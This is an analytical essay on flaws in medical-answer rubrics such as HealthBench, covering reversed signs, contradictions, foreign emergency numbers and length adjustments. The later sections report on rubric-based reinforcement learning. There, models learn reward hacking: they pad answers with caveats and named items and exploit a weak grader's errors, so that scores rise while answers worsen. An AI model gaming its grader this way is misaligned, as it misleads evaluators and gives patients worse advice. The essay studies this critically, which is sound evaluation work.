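A gap in a rubric hides omissions, but a faulty criterion can record an omission in a complete answer. Suppose the physician who wrote the four-part ibuprofen rubric had typed -10 instead of +10 for "mentions the interaction with warfarin". The positive points would then total 15, so a complete answer would score (15 - 10)/15 = 0.33 and an answer without the warning would score 1.00. The grader would have judged both answers correctly against the criteria, so comparing its verdicts with a physician's would not reveal the error.

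### Defects in HealthBench's criteria

Hisada and colleagues found reversed signs like this one when they adapted HealthBench conversations for Japan. In one conversation, the user is with a patient who has severe chest pain and falling blood pressure, and asks whether to call an air ambulance. One criterion, weighted -8, penalizes a reply for telling the user what to do until help arrives, such as monitoring the patient and staying on the line. The physicians changed the weight to +8.

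A single word can have the same effect. Another user asks for a yes or no answer on whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines. One criterion gave 10 points to a reply that "incorrectly states that the herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines". That statement is correct, so a careful grader could decide that a reply making it does not meet the criterion. Another criterion gave 2 points for a concise answer that the mix can cure migraines. The physicians replaced "incorrectly" with "correctly" and turned the 2 points into a penalty.

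Contradictions arose where HealthBench had merged criteria from several physicians. In one conversation, a woman with postpartum depression is breastfeeding and takes sertraline, an antidepressant. She asks when to take her dose so that she feels less groggy. Three of the 21 criteria concern changes to her doses:

- +7 for suggesting that she split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up;
- -10 for recommending such a change without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first;
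- -8 for suggesting that schedule changes always require seeing a healthcare provider first.

The paper's main text describes the +7 and -10 as being about stopping a medication, but both concern skipping or splitting doses. Together, the three criteria produce these totals:

| What the reply says about her doses | Points |
|---|---|
| Ask your psychiatrist whether you could split the dose | +7 |
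| Nothing | 0 |
| Skip a dose when you feel very tired | 7 - 10 = -3 |
| Never change the schedule without seeing your psychiatrist first | -8 |

The most cautious reply gets the lowest total, below one that tells her to skip doses on her own. The physician who wrote the -8 criterion may have been thinking of moving a dose from morning to evening, which is closer to what she asked and may not need an appointment, but the criterion covers every schedule change. A Japanese reviewer objected to the +7 because stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal symptoms and relapse, and the team changed it to -10. The same rubric both rewarded and penalised advice to drink more caffeine, and the team resolved the contradiction by adding a safe daily amount.

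Other defects made criteria hard to judge. One criterion worth -7 reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." Another gives 5 points if the reply contains no factually incorrect information, which a reviewer considered impossible to judge. The same wording appears in eight of the 79 rubrics, and the team kept it in the one where the reviewer had proposed deleting it. The team also deleted mirrored criteria in two conversations, including the one on leg cramps.

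A criterion can also reward sound advice that doesn't belong in the reply. In the rubric for a 50-year-old's question about cancer screening, two criteria gave 7 points each for listing checks for other conditions and for general lifestyle advice, although other criteria penalised straying from the question. The reviewer replaced those two criteria with caveats that fit the question: that symptoms such as blood in the stool call for a medical visit rather than screening, and that a positive stool test should lead to a colonoscopy rather than a repeat test.

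Reviewers flagged 67 problems, and roughly a third of them, about 22, came from the original HealthBench criteria. That is about 2% of the 1,020 criteria reviewed. The true share in these 79 cases is probably higher, because a specialist had edited the criteria before the reviewers saw them. The cases are not a random sample, so the figure can't be applied to HealthBench as a whole.

About 18 of the flagged items came from the language model that drafted the Japanese version. Some of its drafts kept foreign assumptions, and others added requirements. A reply must satisfy every part of a criterion, so each added requirement is one more thing the grader can mark as omitted.

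### Emergency numbers from another country

A criterion that is right where a physician wrote it can be wrong elsewhere. The clearest example is the chest-pain rubric with the Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies against a plain translation of its 25 criteria and against the version adapted for Japan.

A reply from Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance, not to drive, and to use #7119, a Japanese advice line. It scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required the Brazilian numbers 191, 192 or 193 and penalised the reply for not telling the user to take aspirin. The same reply scored 0.84 under the Japanese rubric, though only four of the 25 verdicts differed.

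All 54 replies, three from each of 18 models, failed the translated emergency-number criterion, which a reply could pass only by giving a user in Japan a Brazilian number. When the criterion required 119 instead, 48 passed. The translated rubric therefore recorded 54 omissions when there were at most six. The remaining six replies told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but did not give the number. Whether that is an omission depends on the reader, because an adult who grew up in Japan probably knows the number but a recent arrival may not.

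Replacing names and numbers isn't always enough to adapt a criterion for Japan. In one originally Italian conversation about cough syrup, swapping the Italian product for a Japanese one would have made the criterion penalise an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. The final review also found five criteria that looked Japanese but still contained foreign assumptions. One kind of mistake was naming a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

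### Why the model rankings barely changed

Hisada's team measured the effect of the rubric alone by comparing verdicts on identical replies in the 44 cases where the conversation had not changed.

| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| None, graded again | 7.3% |
| New translation only | 10.7% |
| Adapted to Japan | 25.5% |
| Changed during the final review | 28.3% |
| All criteria with modified text | 17.7% |

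Since 7.3% of verdicts flip when nothing has changed, the new wording accounts for roughly 10 of the 17.7 percentage points. Even so, the models ranked in much the same order under both rubrics across all 79 cases. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.817, meaning that 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed places.

A faulty criterion often affects every model. All 18 models lost the same 9 points over the Brazilian numbers, so their order didn't change. Flipped verdicts also partly cancel out. If 18 of 100 verdicts flip for a model, 10 in its favour and 8 against, it gains only two criteria. On the 44 unchanged conversations, the average score rose by 0.018, with a margin of error that included zero. Differences between models were much larger, with scores from 0.285 to 0.627 on the Japanese version.

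Even when the overall ranking stays similar, individual results can change in ways that matter to someone choosing a model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Weblab-MedLLM by 0.039 under the translated version and by 0.117 under the Japanese one, although some of that increase comes from conversations that had also changed. Qwen3-32B fell from ninth place to fourteenth. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the omission rates are right, because errors that affect all models equally make every rate wrong without changing the order.

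### Safety criteria that clinicians rejected

Physicians also reject many safety criteria written by language models. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records to train a model to advise on the next step in a patient's care. The model received each record only up to a certain point. A second language model, which also received the later events, wrote the question, a reference answer and the rubric. The rubric's criteria had weights from -10 to +10, with negative weights meant to penalise unsafe behaviour.

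Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians then marked each criterion as suitable or unsuitable. Across 230 rubric reviews, they kept only 27 of the 71 negative criteria (38%). They kept 89% of all criteria, which implies they kept roughly 91% of the positive ones.

The other 44 criteria were not necessarily medically wrong. A physician might reject a penalty because no sensible reply would make the mistake, or because the penalty repeats a positive criterion. The surgeons were also stricter in general, rejecting 16.9% of the model's criteria compared with 6.0% for the family physicians. Still, a benchmark that used such penalties without review could deduct points for things that physicians don't consider relevant to the case.

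A required caveat can also be unfair because the rubric writer knew the outcome. Nagar and colleagues report that a few criteria quoted later events from the record, and so could penalise a reasonable answer based only on the earlier part. For example, if a patient develops a rare reaction to a drug two days after the decision, a rubric writer who knows this may require a warning about it, although no doctor would have singled it out beforehand. HealthBench's physicians had no later record of this kind, so the 38% can't be applied to their criteria.

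Physicians' views of what a reply must contain also depended on their specialty. One surgeon wanted it to cover every plausible diagnosis, because missing one could be negligent. One family physician thought it unwise to order every possible test when resources are limited, and wanted the less useful ones marked as optional. The surgeon could therefore accept a criterion such as "fails to suggest a CT scan" as describing a real omission, while the family physician could think the reply was right to leave the scan out.

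### Would clinical guidelines give better criteria?

*GAPS* argues that HealthBench's criteria rest too heavily on individual judgement. Physicians wrote and weighted them without recording why one point mattered more than another or formally linking any criterion to the medical evidence. A reader can't tell whether a required statement reflects an authoritative recommendation or one physician's habit. *GAPS* instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, so each one has a source.

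The Japanese reviewers questioned whether low calcium, magnesium or potassium belongs among the causes of leg cramps, and whether a reply should lose 7 points for suggesting a cold pack. They kept both criteria, with notes. If the criteria had cited sources, the reviewers could have checked the evidence.

Recording the edition of the guideline would help too, because correct caveats go out of date. Hisada and colleagues mention Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure and its 2026 policy on catch-up vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. If each criterion includes the edition it is based on, a benchmark's maintainers can find the criteria to recheck when a new edition appears. The record should also include the country, since American and Japanese guidelines define the stages of high blood pressure differently.

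The main objection is that guidelines don't cover much of what people ask. The check of HealthBench Professional in *Position* gives some idea of how often this happens. These are its results for the 985 criteria that it treated as clinical:

| Result | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 | 89% |
| The guideline has no information on it | 67 | 7% |
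| The guideline contradicts it | 28 | 3% |
| The guideline reports no consensus or a gap in the evidence | 9 | 1% |

On these figures, guidelines cover most of the medical content in chats with clinicians, so the objection is weaker there than one might expect, but it is stronger for conversations with patients. A guideline may cover how to treat postpartum depression but not when a tired mother should take her tablet. It is also unlikely to cover what a chatbot should ask a man who mentions only a sore knee, and the check excluded criteria on context seeking.

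The 28 contradictions are the most likely cases of a wrongly required caveat, but they need to be checked. A language model did the matching, and the researchers estimate that it was wrong in at most 3% of cases, which could be up to about 30 criteria, roughly as many as the contradictions. Even a real contradiction may exist only because the guideline comes from another country or doesn't fit the patient.

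Guideline support also doesn't show that a reply needs the caveat. Good guidelines may have supported all of the 50-year-old's extra health checks, but the reviewer still removed them because they didn't answer the question. A guideline can help establish whether a caveat is true, but a physician who has read the conversation has to decide whether it is necessary.

### Classifying and finding faulty criteria

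Many of these faults fit the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), which Aich and colleagues developed from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. The taxonomy has nine types of fault, and the table applies the seven that most affect required caveats.

| Type of fault | Meaning | Example with a caveat | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Assesses the wrong thing or rests on a false assumption | Requires a Brazilian emergency number in Japan | Records a false omission |
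| Rigid | Is stricter than the question calls for | Accepts only the word "anticoagulant", not "blood thinner" | Records a false omission |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements | Requires the warfarin warning and an alternative painkiller | Hides which part was missing |
| Redundant | Scores one behaviour twice | Rewards a warning and penalises its absence | Counts one omission twice |
| Subjective | Uses evaluative words without explaining them | Requires "appropriate hedging" | Makes the verdict depend on the grader |
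| Ungrounded | Requires a check without saying how to do it | Requires that nothing in the reply is false | Makes the verdict depend on the grader |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out a requirement | Never mentions cold remedies that contain ibuprofen | Hides a real omission |

Two of the faults that the rules count as "misaligned" appear in HealthBench. One is assuming a jurisdiction that the question doesn't mention. The other is penalizing reasonable caveats or safety practices, as the -8 for sending the woman to a healthcare provider arguably does.

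RIFT fits other HealthBench defects less well. None of the nine types covers criteria that contradict each other, although one of the rules refers to a label called "Self-Contradictory". The weight measures that accompany RIFT ignore whether a weight is positive or negative, so they can't detect a reversed sign.

Classifying a known fault is easier than finding an unknown one. Aich and colleagues planted faults in expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks, altering about half of the criteria in each. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the type of fault or say that there was none, and it was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised every misaligned rubric, but only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned were, and it judged only 18% of the sound rubrics to be sound. A model reviewing medical rubrics this way could give physicians many false alarms.

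A simple classifier based on 17 measurements of each rubric did better, at 75.0%. But it compared each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, which nobody has for a rubric already in use.

In the Japanese study, the drafting model detected some internal inconsistencies, including the migraine criterion and the conflict over sertraline, but only the physicians found the criteria that were clinically redundant or overly specific. The specialist who first handled the sertraline case accepted the draft despite the model's flag, and the contradiction remained until a second physician objected.

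Model replies can also help identify suspect criteria. A positive criterion that no model ever meets should be rechecked, and this would have caught the Brazilian emergency numbers, which had 0 passes in 54 replies. A negative criterion that otherwise good replies keep triggering should also be rechecked, because its sign may be reversed. These checks will also flag caveats that models really do leave out. For instance, they would flag all 55 critical criteria that the three models missed in the study by Ismail and colleagues. A physician would have to read each flagged criterion and decide whether the models or the rubric was wrong.

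## Do longer and more cautious answers score higher without being better?

A rubric can reward excessive warnings even when all its criteria are correct. A model can list every possible warning it can generate instead of picking out the ones the physician had in mind. Each warning that matches a positive criterion earns points, and the others don't lower the score unless a negative criterion covers them.

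Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model sort criteria by what the grader has to check. In HealthBench, criteria that reward including something carried 76.1% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 22.5%. Criteria that reward a safety disclaimer, such as advice to speak to a health professional, carried 18.6% on their own.

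Suppose a physician adds four caveats to the four-part, 25-point ibuprofen rubric: 5 points for saying that black stools need urgent care, 4 for mentioning kidney disease, 3 for stomach ulcers and 3 for asthma. The total is now 40 points. The table compares three replies to the man who takes warfarin.

| Reply | Length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin warning, dose, daily limit and food advice | 400 | 0.63 |
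| All eight items, plus ten warnings that don't apply to him | 3,500 | 1.00 |
| The same long list without the warfarin warning | 3,400 | 0.75 |

The third reply has more than a dozen warnings but lacks the warfarin warning he needs, and it still scores higher than the short reply. The second reply includes that warning, but he has to find it among many others.

In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma tested how scores respond to padding and other damage by editing answers that a grader had already scored. Some edits reversed the meaning of statements, some removed parts of the answer and some added irrelevant text. On HealthBench, reversing statements lowered scores sharply, but it often took irrelevant additions to more than 35% of the sentences to lower the score by even 25%.

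An answer probably loses fewer points for needless caveats than for irrelevant text. A grader can easily see that a paragraph about football doesn't belong in a reply about ibuprofen, but a warning about lupus looks like medical advice and might match a rubric criterion.

### HealthBench Professional and its length adjustment

HealthBench Professional, which has 525 clinician conversations and physician-written rubrics, subtracts points for length. *InclusionMed* kept this test in its collection but dropped the original HealthBench, which no longer distinguished well between the models.

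In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the KMed team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, gives the adjustment:

adjusted score = case score - 0.0000294 × (length in characters - 2,000)

A 2,000-character reply keeps its score. Each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by 0.029, or 2.9 points on the 100-point scale that most reports use, and each 1,000 fewer raises it by the same amount. The three replies in the table would score 0.67, 0.96 and 0.71, so their order would not change.

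The adjustment is small compared with what a matching caveat can add. A 150-character warning lowers the score by 0.0044, while meeting a 3-point criterion in the 40-point rubric raises it by 0.075. A model that is guessing therefore gains on average by adding the warning if it has more than a 6% chance of matching such a criterion. Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench Professional rubrics average only about two criteria. One match may therefore be worth half the points, in which case the model gains on average if its chance of a match is above 0.9%, although most guesses will miss with so few criteria.

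A useful caveat's effect on the score depends on whether the physician thought of it. No criterion covers the warning about cold remedies, for example, so adding it lowers the score by 0.0044, the same as a needless warning of equal length. Ten useful but unlisted caveats would lower the score by 0.044, because the length penalty depends only on the number of characters.

### The gap between ChatGPT and physicians

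OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists the scores:

| Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
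| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built and ran the test, and its own model came first, although anyone can download the data and repeat it. OpenAI also made the test deliberately hard. About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. The scores therefore don't show how physicians and models compare on typical questions.

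Length could account for part of the 15.3-point gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians, but we would need the average length of their replies to work out how much. Suppose the physicians averaged 1,000 characters and ChatGPT 4,000, and that both scores include the length adjustment. Without it, the physicians would score 40.8 and ChatGPT 64.9, a gap of 24.1 points, so the adjustment would already have removed 8.8 points of ChatGPT's lead.

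The remaining gap could still depend on length. A physician writing to a colleague may leave out caveats the colleague already knows, and gets no points for them. The adjustment compensates for this only slightly, since even an empty reply gains 5.9 points. But the physicians and the ordinary GPT-5.4 are only 4.4 points apart, so differences in writing style might decide which of them scores higher. Style is less likely to explain the whole lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also beat the ordinary GPT-5.4 by 10.9 points. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

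Newer general models have reached a similar level. The KMed team lists adjusted scores of 59.08 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.76 for Claude Opus 5. Its own model, KMed-31B, scored 50.20 without step-by-step reasoning and 59.18 with it before the adjustment for length, which lowered its score by at least seven points to 43.10. Comparing the unadjusted 59.18 with GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted 59.08 would therefore give the false impression that the two models were level.

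### Rubrics as training rewards

Padding becomes a bigger problem when developers train a model on rubric scores. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If extra caveats raise the score, the model learns to add them everywhere.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions with model-written rubrics. Three newer models then rated its answers from 1 to 7 without seeing a rubric. The table shows the average ratings before and after training, first on questions like those used in training and then on HealthBench.

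| Quality | Similar questions, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On questions like those used in training, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest rise of any criterion type. The model had learned to include the disclaimers that the rubrics required, but the judges rated its answers slightly less safe than before.

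The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers made more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. But when a model's answer to the same question met more of the criteria that reward inclusion, its share of wrong claims hardly changed. The drop in factual correctness may therefore be due more to the number of claims than to the model becoming less careful about each one.

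The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the training-like questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The instructions for the comparison without the rubric partly explain the reversal, since they required the judges to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The judges were language models, and no physician compared the answers. The reversal was smaller on HealthBench. Among the 718 questions where both methods produced a winner, judges preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubric and the original on 57% without it.

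Those results come from training with a fairly accurate grader, GPT-OSS-120B. With a weaker grader, GPT-4o mini, the model also learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. A panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credit, measured by weight, at first and 65% by the end. The training reward kept rising, but the model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Many of the mistakes were the kinds of over-crediting described earlier.

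### Is length itself the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents evidence that a model can pad its answers without making them long. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and tested it on two kinds of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria written for a single conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which were not used in training.

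When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both consensus criteria for that conversation, one of which prohibits burying the referral in verbose text.

The researchers then limited the model to half the response length during training. Its answers became 42% shorter, but the consensus score was still only 27.1. Grouping related criteria and giving points only if the answer met every criterion in a group helped more. This raised the consensus score to 34.9 without changing the wording of the criteria, but the score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

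They explain this by the price of each item. Before any training, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | -0.9 |

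Since rewording alone moves the reward by about a point, the last two edits had almost no effect. A model could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more item and score higher. A length limit doesn't change how much each item adds to the reward, so a short answer can still be a list of easily named items. The same objection applies to the adjustment in HealthBench Professional, which slightly reduces the gain from each item but doesn't make the important one count for more.

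### When extra caution is an improvement

Many answers are too short because they leave out things the user needs. The warning about black stools could get the man with the sore knee to hospital in time, so a rubric should reward it. If a model adds this warning after training, its answer becomes longer, more cautious and better.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, both scores rose when the researchers trained the same model to imitate good sample answers instead of rewarding it for points. Its HealthBench score rose by about nine points, and its consensus score rose from 54.1 to 66.3. This suggests that more complete answers don't have to bury the main point, and that the damage came from the way the model pursued points.

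Yang and colleagues report encouraging results from training with Health-SCORE's reusable criteria. They grouped similar criteria from HealthBench's health data tasks and, with experts' help, reduced them to 29 general principles, such as not inventing details. For each question, a language model rates how relevant each principle is and keeps the most relevant ones. The reward is then an average over the selected principles:

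- +1 for each positive principle that the answer meets;
- -1 for each negative principle that it meets;
- 0 for every other principle.

An answer that meets four of five selected positive principles gets 0.8. Yang's team tested the trained models against the physicians' original criteria and on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of safety and effectiveness. They report that the models performed about as well as models trained on criteria people wrote for each case.

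Putting the principles in the prompt instead of using them for training also helped. The context awareness score rose from 0.225 to 0.497, while completeness rose only from 0.573 to 0.593. A model that was just adding content would probably have gained more on completeness. But these are still rubric scores, and Mahmoud's results show that such scores can rise while answers get worse in other ways.

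Physicians can also write criteria that penalize padding. Suppose the expanded ibuprofen rubric takes away 10 points for "lists precautions that don't apply to the user". The long reply with the warfarin warning drops from 1.00 to 0.75, and the long reply without it drops from 0.75 to 0.50, below the short reply's 0.63. Physicians can penalize needless hedges and questions in the same way. But they have to foresee the padding and make the penalty large enough. With a penalty of only 3 points, the long reply without the warfarin warning would score 0.68 and still beat the short one.

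### Separating padding from improvement

Comparing the scores of long and short answers can't settle the question, because long answers may contain more useful caveats as well as more padding. An experiment would have to add each kind of text separately:

1. Physicians who have not seen the rubric read each question and sort possible caveats into useful and needless ones for that user.
2. Researchers make three versions of the same answer: the original, one with a useful caveat added, and one with a needless caveat of the same length.
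3. A grader scores all three against the rubric.
4. Other physicians, who don't know the scores, choose the version they would send to the user.

If only the useful caveat raises the score, the rubric rewards improvement. If both raise it by the same amount, the rubric rewards padding, and if neither does, the rubric doesn't cover the useful caveat. The physicians' choices would show whether doctors who see the whole answer agree with the sorting in the first step.

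Grading caveats one at a time won't show whether a long list hides the main warning. To test that, researchers could show some people the 400-character reply and others the 3,500-character one, then ask whether someone on warfarin should take ibuprofen. If fewer people answer correctly after reading the long reply, its extra warnings have made it less safe, even though it scores 1.00.

Researchers could compare whole models by giving them the same length limit and having physicians choose between their answers without seeing a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a version of this test with language models as judges. It compares two models, both limited to 2,048 tokens. One was trained on ordinary rubric points, and the other on grouped criteria with added conditions for failing a group. The judges preferred the second model's answer in 83% of the medical pairs that had a winner.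 Because of the shared limit, length alone is unlikely to explain the result, but physicians would still need to confirm that the preferred answers are better.
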